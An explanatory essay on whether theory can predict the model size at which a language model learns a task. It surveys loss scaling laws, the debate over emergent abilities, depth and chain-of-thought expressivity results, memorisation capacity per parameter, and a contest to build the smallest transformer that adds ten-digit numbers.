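# Can a Theory Predict When an AI Model of a Given Size Will Learn a Given Task?

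## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the beginning of a document, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Before developers pay for a large model, they train a series of small ones, plot how well each predicts text, and extend the trend to forecast how well the large one will. The forecast is usually good enough to use. They have no comparable method for predicting which tasks the large model will be able to do, such as adding long numbers or finding the fault in a program.

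CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the gap with three-digit addition. Language models added badly up to a certain scale and then improved abruptly, while their prediction of internet text improved smoothly with scale. Researchers call abilities that appear this suddenly emergent abilities, and they disagree about how real the jumps are.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) pointed out this gap in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, warning that smooth gains in prediction might conceal changes in what a model can do, just as an economy's steady growth does not reveal the specific technologies behind it. Nearly seven years later, OpenAI published its prediction scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that it had not been clear beforehand that particular abilities would appear at the scores where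 they did. The question is whether a theory could predict the size and training at which a model will learn a given task.

### What goes into a training run

A network's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size is its number of parameters, N. The parameters start with random values. The training program takes a stretch of text, compares the network's predictions with the tokens that followed, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made those tokens more probable. It repeats this until it has processed D tokens in total. A seed fixes the random starting values, and two runs that differ only in their seed can learn different things.

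Loss measures how well a model predicts text held out from training. The model gives a probability to each token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of those probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95. Log-perplexity is another name for this loss.

The training compute of a run is about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and in about four more operations in the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in full for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and each count was within about 10% of the formula's estimate.

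All of this describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training comes afterwards and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It shapes how the model uses what it has learned and can add abilities. The training regime is everything about training apart from N: the text, its order and amount, the objective, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and any post-training.

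### Forecasting the loss

Kaplan and colleagues trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell along power laws. With plenty of text available, each doubling of N cut the loss by about 5%. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a single formula to the final losses:

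L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even if they are perfectly trained. B/D^b is the extra loss from stopping training after D tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that the same team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and dividing 406.4 by that gives a parameter term of 0.083. For the data term, 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, which gives 0.163. The loss is the sum of these two terms and the floor of 1.69.

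Gopher and Llama 3 8B are useful comparisons. Gopher was earlier and larger than Chinchilla, with about the same compute budget. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, for a very long time. The figures for Llama 3 8B come from the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total with E = 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
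| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.95 |

Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size but comes out ahead, as it also did in practice across a large range of tests. The Llama row is a much rougher estimate, because Meta used different text, tokenized it differently, and trained far beyond the range of the runs used to fit the formula. Taken at face value, though, the row puts a model of 8 billion parameters level with one nearly nine times as large. So we can't say what a model of 8 billion parameters can learn without specifying the regime.

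Small details of the regime can also change the curve. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, to a little over three times their original size. Hoffmann's team traced part of the disagreement to the schedule on which the optimiser's adjustments shrink during a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less text look less effective than it is. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the teams also counted N differently. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, while Hoffmann's included them.

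The 2022 constants were fitted to past training runs, and a later check revised them. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The original paper had rounded its exponents too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values, which the original team confirmed. With the new constants, the Chinchilla calculation gives about 1.97.

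The predicted loss rose only from 1.94 to 1.97, but its parts changed much more. The floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82, and the part that the formula attributes to limited data fell by more than half, from 0.163 to 0.075. The first fit therefore forecast Chinchilla's loss quite well but gave inaccurate estimates of how unpredictable text is and how much additional text would help.

Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the formula only to the runs in Hoffmann's data that used less compute, then used it to forecast runs that used up to 50 times as much compute. The forecasts got worse as this gap widened. Their alternative simplifies training to a network moving downhill on an idealised bowl with infinitely many dimensions. A network of N parameters can move along only N of them, and random noise disturbs each step. In their experiments,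 this model forecast loss at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs they fitted, though only for networks of up to about 2 billion parameters.

Loss forecasts therefore work within a family of models trained with a fixed recipe, though some formulas work better than others. It is less clear why they work. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that Hoffmann's formula lacks theoretical support and often fits significantly worse than other methods. Kaplan and colleagues conceded that they had no solid theory for any of their own laws, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism.

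Even a perfect forecast of loss would not show which tasks a model can do, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose one ten-digit sum appears in every hundred million tokens of text, with each digit a token. A model that guesses the ten digits of the answer at random has a loss of about 2.3 per digit, or 23 in total, while a model that adds perfectly has a loss of zero. Learning to add would then lower the average loss per token by about 0.00000023, which is far too small a change for the fitted curves to resolve.

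### The question, stated exactly

Suppose a model of size N is trained under training regime R from a random seed, then given an item drawn at random from task T. We want to know the probability p(T, R, N) that it answers correctly. We also want to know the threshold, which is the smallest N at which p reaches a chosen level of success, say 90%.

The probability p covers two kinds of chance, which a forecast should separate. If p is 50%, every run might produce a model that gets half the sums right, or half the runs might produce a model that gets them all right. The difference matters to someone who can afford only one large run. The forecast also needs to specify the task. For ten-digit addition, that means stating the wording of the question, the number of attempts, and whether the model may write out its working or use a calculator.

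"Learnable at size N" can mean four different things, and ten-digit addition separates them.

A task is *expressible* at size N if a network of that size could do it with some setting of its weights, whether or not training would find that setting. Any facts the task needs are supplied in the prompt. Ten-digit addition is expressible even in a tiny network, because weights set by hand could carry out the schoolbook method, which works column by column and needs only a table of a hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying.

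A task is *storable* if the weights also have room for the facts that the prompt leaves out. For example, the exercise could instead be to add the ten-digit account numbers of two named customers of a bank with a billion customers. A random ten-digit number takes about 33 bits to record, so the full list takes about 33 billion bits. A network with a million parameters of 16 bits each has only 16 million bits, so it could not store the account numbers, even though it could do the addition. The room a task needs also depends on the method. A network that memorised answers instead of carrying would need an entry for each of roughly 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, which is more than any network yet built could store.

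A task is *found* if training under the stated regime produces weights that perform it. Training may fail to find plain ten-digit addition even though storage is no obstacle. When such sums are very rare in the text, they contribute almost nothing to the weight adjustments, and the network may learn shortcuts instead. It might estimate the leading digit from the rough size of the numbers, get the last digit from the two numbers' last digits, and guess the middle digits, where the carries matter. A regime with more arithmetic, or conceivably a different seed, might produce a network that can add.

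A task is *shown* if the trained model does it when asked in the stated way. A model that learned addition from worked columns in textbooks might answer a bare question wrongly but get it right when asked to set out the columns. CSET notes that telling a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematical tasks with no further training. Bringing out an ability in this way is called elicitation. The line between having an ability and showing it is a little blurred, because writing out steps gives the network extra computation as well as a hint, and whether the model already had the ability depends partly on whether the task allows it to write out steps.

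For ten-digit addition without a calculator, each of these conditions can hold only if the ones before it do. If no network below some size can express the task, the threshold must therefore be at least that size. Proving that a network of some size can express the task does not give an upper bound, because training may never find the right weights. Zhao similarly divides the theory of deep learning into what networks can represent, what training reaches, and what carries over to examples outside the training data. Results in these areas rest on different assumptions, and a result in one does not automatically transfer to another.

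### What counts as a prediction

A claim about a threshold is a prediction only if its author made it before anyone trained the model, for a named task, with a stated error, and without fitting a curve to scores on that same task.

It matters when a prediction is made, because patterns are easy to find once the results are in. Critics of emergent abilities showed that the jump in three-digit addition looks gradual if each correct digit earns partial credit. CSET points out that the critics devised such measures only after others had noticed the jumps, so it remains unclear whether anyone could have used them to predict the jumps.

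Chinchilla shows why the task has to be named. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that Gopher's compute budget would be better used on a model about a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much text. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it confirmed their prediction about how to divide the budget. Chinchilla also scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, but their formula does not predict that score or any other exam score.

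A forecast of "around ten billion parameters" can hardly be proved wrong unless it comes with a margin of error, and that margin has to be accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would require about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team probably did fewer than 500. The same fault in the fitting program that shifted the constants also shrank the error bars.

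The ban on fitting scores from the same task is the strictest condition and the most open to argument. If small models get 2%, 5% and 11% of ten-digit sums right, extending that curve to a larger model may work well, and a developer who has such scores has good reason to use them. But this is extrapolation, and it can't be used when every small model scores zero. It also cannot predict how far the threshold would move if the training text contained ten times as many sums.

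## Whether abilities appear at a threshold at all

Extending a curve from small models fails when they all score zero, as seemed to happen on many tasks in 2022. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected these cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and most later work uses this definition. On a chart of score against scale, the line stays flat at the level of guessing and then climbs. Critics soon asked whether that shape comes from the models or from the way researchers score them.

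### The original claim

Wei and colleagues gathered results from five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Their main examples used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few solved problems before the new one and the model gets no further training. Eight tasks showed the pattern, including arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and the MMLU exam.

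On short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models of about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 failed Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was to blame and suggested a different design. PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without that redesign.

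Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and they did not claim that any ability requires a particular scale. Their own data support the warning. The two arithmetic figures differ by a factor of five. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from many contributors, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, even though PaLM was smaller and had used less training compute. How a model is trained can matter even more. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to make progress on four- and five-digit sums, but fine-tuning a model to write out its working began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters.

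### How scoring can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that models improve smoothly, and that researchers create the apparent jumps in ability by choosing measures that give no credit for partial success.

Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is that probability raised to the tenth power.

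| Accuracy on each digit | Average digits right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

A model whose accuracy per digit rises from 0.5 to 0.9 has made most of the progress toward learning to add, yet it still gets about two sums in three wrong. Raising accuracy per digit from 0.9 to 0.99 then lifts the score from 35% to 90%. A small test usually misses the early progress. If the true score is 0.1%, a test of 100 sums will record zero about nine times in ten.

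To bring in model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed for illustration that the loss on each digit falls as a power law, (c/N)^b, where c and b are constants. Converting that loss back into a probability and raising it to the power L gives, for an answer of L digits:

accuracy = exp(−L × (c/N)^b)

This formula has no threshold size. It also implies that longer answers need larger models, because the N required for a given accuracy is proportional to L^(1/b).

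The formula fits the best-known example well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the scores on three-digit addition as 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The formula predicts that minus the natural logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of N. It falls from 4.61 to 2.53 between the two smaller models, which makes b about 0.78. Extrapolating to 175 billion parameters with this value gives an accuracy of 72%, not far from the observed 80%. A straight line through the same two scores on the usual chart of accuracy against the logarithm of size gives 32%.

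Smooth improvement would therefore produce roughly this leap from 8% to 80%. That is much easier to see once the third score is known, because rounding in the two small scores can move the forecast anywhere between 60% and 83%. The formula also assumes that all digits are equally hard and that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is true.

### Testing the explanation

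Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They scored the same answers in two ways. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. Under token edit distance, which counts the tokens to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, it improved steadily. When they generated more test items, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula implies.

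They then searched BIG-Bench for jumps automatically, using a score that compares the total change across model sizes with the typical change from one size to the next. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred measures showed any sign of emergence. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92% appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the right option its highest probability and 0 otherwise, so a small rise in that probability can move the grade from 0 to 1.

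The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly depends on how often people used those two measures. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They took tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored the same outputs with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave the right answer. The jumps disappeared under the new measure.

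"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes experiments that deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One experiment used autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and try to rebuild it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. Networks that read handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single images, but appeared to jump when an answer counted only if several images were all read correctly.

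These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that it creates every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly declined to claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. The science committee of the US House of Representatives was less careful and described the 2022 claim as debunked, according to CSET.

Wei and colleagues had raised the same possibility themselves. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already falling at model sizes where the ordinary score was still flat. But they could not use the loss to predict where the score would start to rise.

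### When only the whole answer counts

Jason Wei replied to the critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023). He wrote that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that although 37 is closer than −2.591, giving it partial credit is little evidence of whether the model can add. He thought smooth measures would be valuable if they could predict a larger model's exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Later work has made progress on this. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes studies in which continuous measures on much smaller models forecast scores on several benchmarks.

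Wei also considered the objection that jumps reflect gaps between the model sizes developers train. Nobody expects a model with 1,000,001 parameters to be far better than one with 1,000,000, so with enough models in between, the curve would presumably look continuous. He accepted this but thought it changed little, because a forecaster who has only the flat part of the curve still can't use it to predict the rise.

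In his 2023 essay *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Boaz Barak accepts much of both positions. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle, whose jumps get steadily higher while the chance of clearing it rises sharply. If, for example, the jumps vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, an athlete who averages 90 centimetres clears the hurdle about 2% of the time, and one who averages 110 centimetres clears it about 98%. Zhao likewise defines a binary ability as a continuous underlying score that has to pass a level set by the task.

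Barak nevertheless rejects the conclusion that all emergence is a mirage. A long chain of reasoning succeeds only if nearly every step does, so the all-or-nothing score reflects how the task works. Explaining emergence as smooth improvement also requires a list of the steps, which people often lack until someone has solved the task. The steps are obvious when adding numbers digit by digit, but much harder to identify when finding the fault in a program.

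CSET's more worrying example is a RAND Corporation experiment that tested whether language models helped people plan biological attacks. Groups with and without a model spent hundreds of hours on their plans. Some easily measured quantity might predict the scale at which the result of such an experiment would change, but CSET doubts that finding it would be straightforward.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain how a jump can arise, but they don't give a general way to forecast one. To use their explanation as a forecast, someone would have to identify the parts of the task in advance, measure how well small models do each part, and know how the parts combine.

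### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

Some jumps remain when researchers change the scoring. Wei pointed to the task of transcribing words from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where even the loss curve bends sharply at a certain scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that the turning point on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, stayed the same whether performance was scored by accuracy, the probability of the correct choice or the Brier score. So at least some jumps on multiple-choice tasks need an explanation other than the scoring.

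More recent tests track abilities during training as well as across model sizes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) measured the probability of the correct token in Pythia, a family of openly available models. This measure has no cutoff, yet abilities still appeared sharply, both during training and from one size to the next. The paper links the jumps to attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens. Some tasks require the network to attend to a few particular tokens and ignore the rest, and performance rises quickly once it has learned which ones.

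Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks on addition problems of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit problems. They scored each answer by the highest loss on any single token. Like exact match, this measure gives a bad score for even one bad token, but it changes continuously. At some sizes, networks that differed only in their random seed still split into a group that had learned to handle longer sums and a group that had not. If the cutoff in exact match had caused the split, the continuous measure should have shown scores between the two groups.

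Other evidence points towards gradual learning. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) followed BIG-Bench tasks whose scores jump between fully trained models of different sizes, and found that scores on these tasks rose fairly smoothly during training. This need not contradict the Pythia result. A task score is an average over many items, so if a model masters different items at different times, the average can rise gradually even though the score on each item jumps.

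*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) shows how an average can hide sudden changes. Its method splits the change in loss on each example into contributions from different directions of movement in the network's weights, then groups examples whose contributions change similarly during training. Groups corresponding to particular grammatical constructions improved suddenly along some directions, although the ordinary loss on the same examples fell smoothly. Sometimes one group got worse as another got better, so their changes partly cancelled out in the total.

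An abrupt drop in loss can also follow gradual changes in a network's weights. Barak describes an experiment on parity, in which he and his colleagues trained a network to tell whether the number of ones among certain hidden positions in a string was odd or even. The error and the loss both dropped abruptly, but the weights on those positions had been growing gradually since long before the drop. Whether the learning looked sudden or gradual therefore depended on whether a researcher tracked only the loss or tracked those weights.

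Replacing exact match with a continuous measure doesn't settle whether an ability appeared suddenly, because different continuous measures can give conflicting results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases of sudden improvement but not others. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

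### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues think that people arguing over jumps have overlooked what emergence means. In the study of complex systems, they write, a property is emergent when a new and much shorter description of the system can predict its behaviour without the underlying details. Emergence in this sense need not be abrupt. For example, someone studying the flow of water can use pressure and total mass and ignore the positions of individual molecules. Those variables are coarse-grained, meaning that each summarises many small details.

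They list five conditions, of which at least some should typically hold:

- adding more components produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description;
- the system passes through a rapid transition, as water does when it freezes, and its new organisation calls for a new description;
- the system uses compressed representations of what it has learned;
- it finds a new set of basic elements from which it can build up the regularities in its data;
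- what it learned for one task helps it with different tasks.

Scores can jump without making a new, simpler account of the system possible. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that fails until someone adds its final loop and then works perfectly. They worry that something similar may happen in language models, which training shapes one parameter at a time using an enormous body of human knowledge. Physicists can be surprised when simple particles following simple rules produce a crystal with complicated properties, but it is harder to say what should count as surprising in a model trained on so much human writing.

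The most instructive example from Krakauer and colleagues involves no increase in scale. Researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board. If the network uses that representation to choose legal moves, someone could predict its behaviour from the state of the board without tracking every weight. Krakauer and colleagues regard the evidence as incomplete. They see only weak evidence that the representation causes the network's predictions, and another study suggested that the representation was really a large collection of rules of thumb.

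Zhao sets a similar standard for calling an ability mechanistically emergent. The ability must have an underlying mechanism, and the evidence should include interventions, such as disabling the suspected part of the network or replacing its activity with activity recorded on a different input. If the ability disappears or changes as expected, the mechanism probably produces it.

Few claims about language models would currently meet this definition. It is also of limited help to a developer who wants to know whether the next model will be able to add, since an ability can matter a great deal without being emergent in this sense. But a short internal description would be a good starting point for a theory of thresholds. If a network adds by carrying from column to column, one can ask how many parameters carrying requires and how much practice the network needs in training to learn it. Benchmark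 scores alone don't identify a mechanism that could be studied this way. Krakauer and colleagues concede that no theory yet identifies in advance which tasks need a qualitative change inside the network and which need only more of what it already does.

### A threshold needs a success level and a measure

The previous section's definition of a threshold still applies however these disputes are settled, because even a smooth curve passes 90% at some size if it climbs that high. The curve's steepness affects how easily a forecaster can anticipate the crossing and how much a small error in the forecast matters.

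However, the answer depends considerably on the success level chosen, even for the same task and family of models. Wei and colleagues put the onset of three-digit addition in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters because they were looking for a rise above guessing. At that size the model still got 92% of the sums wrong. The smooth curve fitted earlier to the two smaller models reaches 50% accuracy at about 70 billion parameters and 90% at about 780 billion. Both estimates are rough and probably somewhat too high, since the model with 175 billion parameters got 80% of the sums right.

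The model size needed also depends on how accuracy is measured. If the answer has three digits and each is equally hard, then on the same curve a model reaches 90% accuracy on individual digits at about 190 billion parameters, roughly a quarter of the size needed to get 90% of whole sums right.

A theory of thresholds must therefore state both the success level and the measure. It can use a smooth quantity, such as the loss on each digit, if it also specifies how to convert that quantity into the score people care about. It must also allow for performance that falls as models grow. Wei cites tasks on which performance gets worse over several increases in size before rising sharply, so even after one model passes the chosen level, a larger one may fall below it.

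## The smallest network that could do a task

Size thresholds estimated from test scores depend on the measure used and on which models developers have trained. Researchers can derive some limits on size without test scores, by working out what a network could do with the best possible weights. These limits concern the first two meanings of "learnable", whether a task is expressible and whether it is storable.

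### How many steps a network can take

Large language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from other positions to each token's position, and a small network then processes the result at each position separately. A layer handles all positions at once, but the layers run one after another, so a model with 32 layers has 32 sequential stages, however many parameters each layer has.

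Some tasks that look sequential need few stages. People add from right to left because each column may need a carry from the one before. But whether a column receives a carry depends only on the nearest column to its right whose two digits do not add up to nine. If those digits add up to ten or more, the column receives a carry, and otherwise it does not. A network can check every column at the same time, so ten-digit addition does not need ten stages.

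Tracking shuffled cups is harder. Suppose the prompt lists a long series of swaps among five different cups in a row, and the network must work out their final order. Researchers widely believe that no fixed number of parallel stages can do this for lists of every length. A network could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, but each doubling of the list's length would add another round.

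Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits of simple gates, each of which outputs yes or no depending on whether enough of its inputs are on. They proved that circuits of fixed depth (the longest path from input to output) can imitate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. If standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, no such transformer can solve every system of linear equations exactly, whatever its weights. More speculatively, they suggested that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. That would be a problem for developers, because parallel processing makes training at a huge scale practical.

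The proof concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so it does not give a minimum size for any real model. Merrill and Sabharwal note that transformers might solve the same problems easily when inputs are short. The mathematical idealisation also matters, because different ways of modelling layer normalisation, a routine rescaling step, can drastically change what a transformer can express (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*).

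*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) later gave numbers relating depth to input length. It studied regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check in one reading from left to right. Tracking the cups is a problem of this kind, since five cups have only 120 possible orders. The paper's construction needs 32 layers for strings of up to 107 symbols and 80 layers for about 440,000, so each doubling of the length requires about four more layers. For deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph, 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion.

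So with the right weights, a 32-layer network could follow about a hundred swaps. A cleverer construction might need fewer layers, so these depths are sufficient but may not be necessary. Extra width is a poor substitute for depth. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the width of a fixed-depth network would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the input length. Two networks with the same number of parameters can therefore differ in what they can express, and a theory that uses only N would not account for this.

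They also trained networks on hard regular languages. The depth needed for training to succeed grew with the logarithm of the string length, as the theory predicted, although they needed experiments to find the exact coefficients. For this type of task, the theory of what a network can express was a good guide to what it could learn in training.

### What writing out the steps adds

A model gets around the depth limit by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, and the network runs through all its layers again. In the cup problem, it can write down the order of the cups after every swap. Each order is easy to work out from the previous one, so a longer list of swaps needs more writing but not more layers.

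*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer can compute every regular language if it can take a number of intermediate steps proportional to the input length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the transformer can compute anything that a circuit of similarly bounded size can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the network gains little power if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input length.

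A network that is too small to answer immediately may therefore be large enough if it can write out enough steps. Part of the benefit seems to come from the writing itself, since models improve even when the worked examples in their prompts contain incorrect reasoning. However, according to the 2023 paper, transformers may not learn to use the steps effectively.

### How many facts fit in the weights

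If a fact is missing from the prompt and the network cannot infer it, the weights have to store it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information the weights can store. They trained models on controlled sets of synthetic facts, each with a form like "USA, capital, Washington D.C.", so that they could calculate how many bits of information the facts contained. They then estimated how many of those bits each model had stored.

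With enough repetition in training, the models stored a maximum of about 2 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce this. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the contents of English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Training conditions also affected how much models stored. They stored considerably more knowledge when each training text began with the domain name of its source, such as wikipedia.org, because they learned which sites were rich in facts.

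Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters on uniformly random data, which contains no patterns, so a model can only predict it by memorising it. For example, a random symbol from an alphabet of 1,024 takes 10 bits to record. If a trained model gives the correct symbol a probability of one in four, identifying it takes only 2 more bits, so the model has memorised 8. They enlarged the dataset until the total number of bits memorised stopped rising, and took that plateau as the model's capacity.

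The two figures probably differ because the experiments tested different tasks. To store a fact usefully, a network has to connect a name with its attributes and produce the answer when asked. It also has to learn the language in which the facts appear. A network trained on random sequences only has to reproduce them, so more of it is free for storage. Differences in training length and architecture may also contribute.

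*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from their factual knowledge, combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured only about 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer transformers that had to memorise random labels. A forecast should therefore use a capacity figure measured on the same family of models, trained in a similar way.

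An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A register lists the birth date, birthplace and employer of a billion people. A birth date within the past century takes about 15 bits to store, a birthplace among 33,000 towns takes another 15, and an employer among a million takes about 20. If these details are unrelated, each person's record takes about 50 bits and the whole register about 50 billion.

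| Bits stored per parameter | Where the figure comes from | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Every bit of a 16-bit parameter | 3.1 billion |
| 3.6 | Random data | 14 billion |
| 2 | Synthetic facts | 25 billion |
| 0.785 | Random labels in small networks | 64 billion |

Only the 16-bit figure gives a strict limit. Three billion 16-bit parameters contain 48 billion bits in total, so they have fewer possible settings than there are possible registers, and no training method can change that. The other figures describe what particular training methods achieved. The estimate of 25 billion is more useful to a developer, but a better training method could lower it.

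When a task requires storage, scores also rise gradually with network size instead of jumping. At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 12.5 billion parameters could hold half the register. If success means getting 90% of the records right, the threshold falls to about 22.5 billion parameters.

Real facts are harder to count because many can be partly guessed from others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. With fewer passes, a network of the same size would retain less.

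These calculations don't apply if a network can replace the stored answers with a rule. Song and Ye trained networks on division in a number system that wraps around at a prime number, as hours do on a clock. For the prime 113, the training set had 6,328 problems. Storing the answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits, or roughly 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits each. The first networks to solve nearly all the problems, including ones they had not seen in training, were slightly smaller than that, so they must have learned something more compact than a list of answers.

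### The smallest network that can add

AdderBoard, a public contest in 2026, tested how small a network could be and still add two ten-digit numbers. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, started it after asking two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could for the task. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644.

An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. It must use attention and write its answer one digit at a time, and the surrounding program may not do any of the arithmetic. The board ranks trained networks separately from networks whose weights were set by hand.

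By April 2026, the leaderboard's record for a network with hand-set weights was 10 parameters. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) later reported a 5-parameter network that an AI agent designed in eight minutes. The network answered all 10,010 of the contest's test sums correctly. Ganesan gives the previous best as 10 parameters under strict counting, or 6 if a disputed entry is included.

The five-parameter network has a single attention layer. The two numbers have ten digits each and a plus sign between them, so digits with the same place value are eleven positions apart, and a wave that repeats every eleven positions can line them up. The network computes each carry from the digits it has already written, so its answer also serves as its chain of thought.

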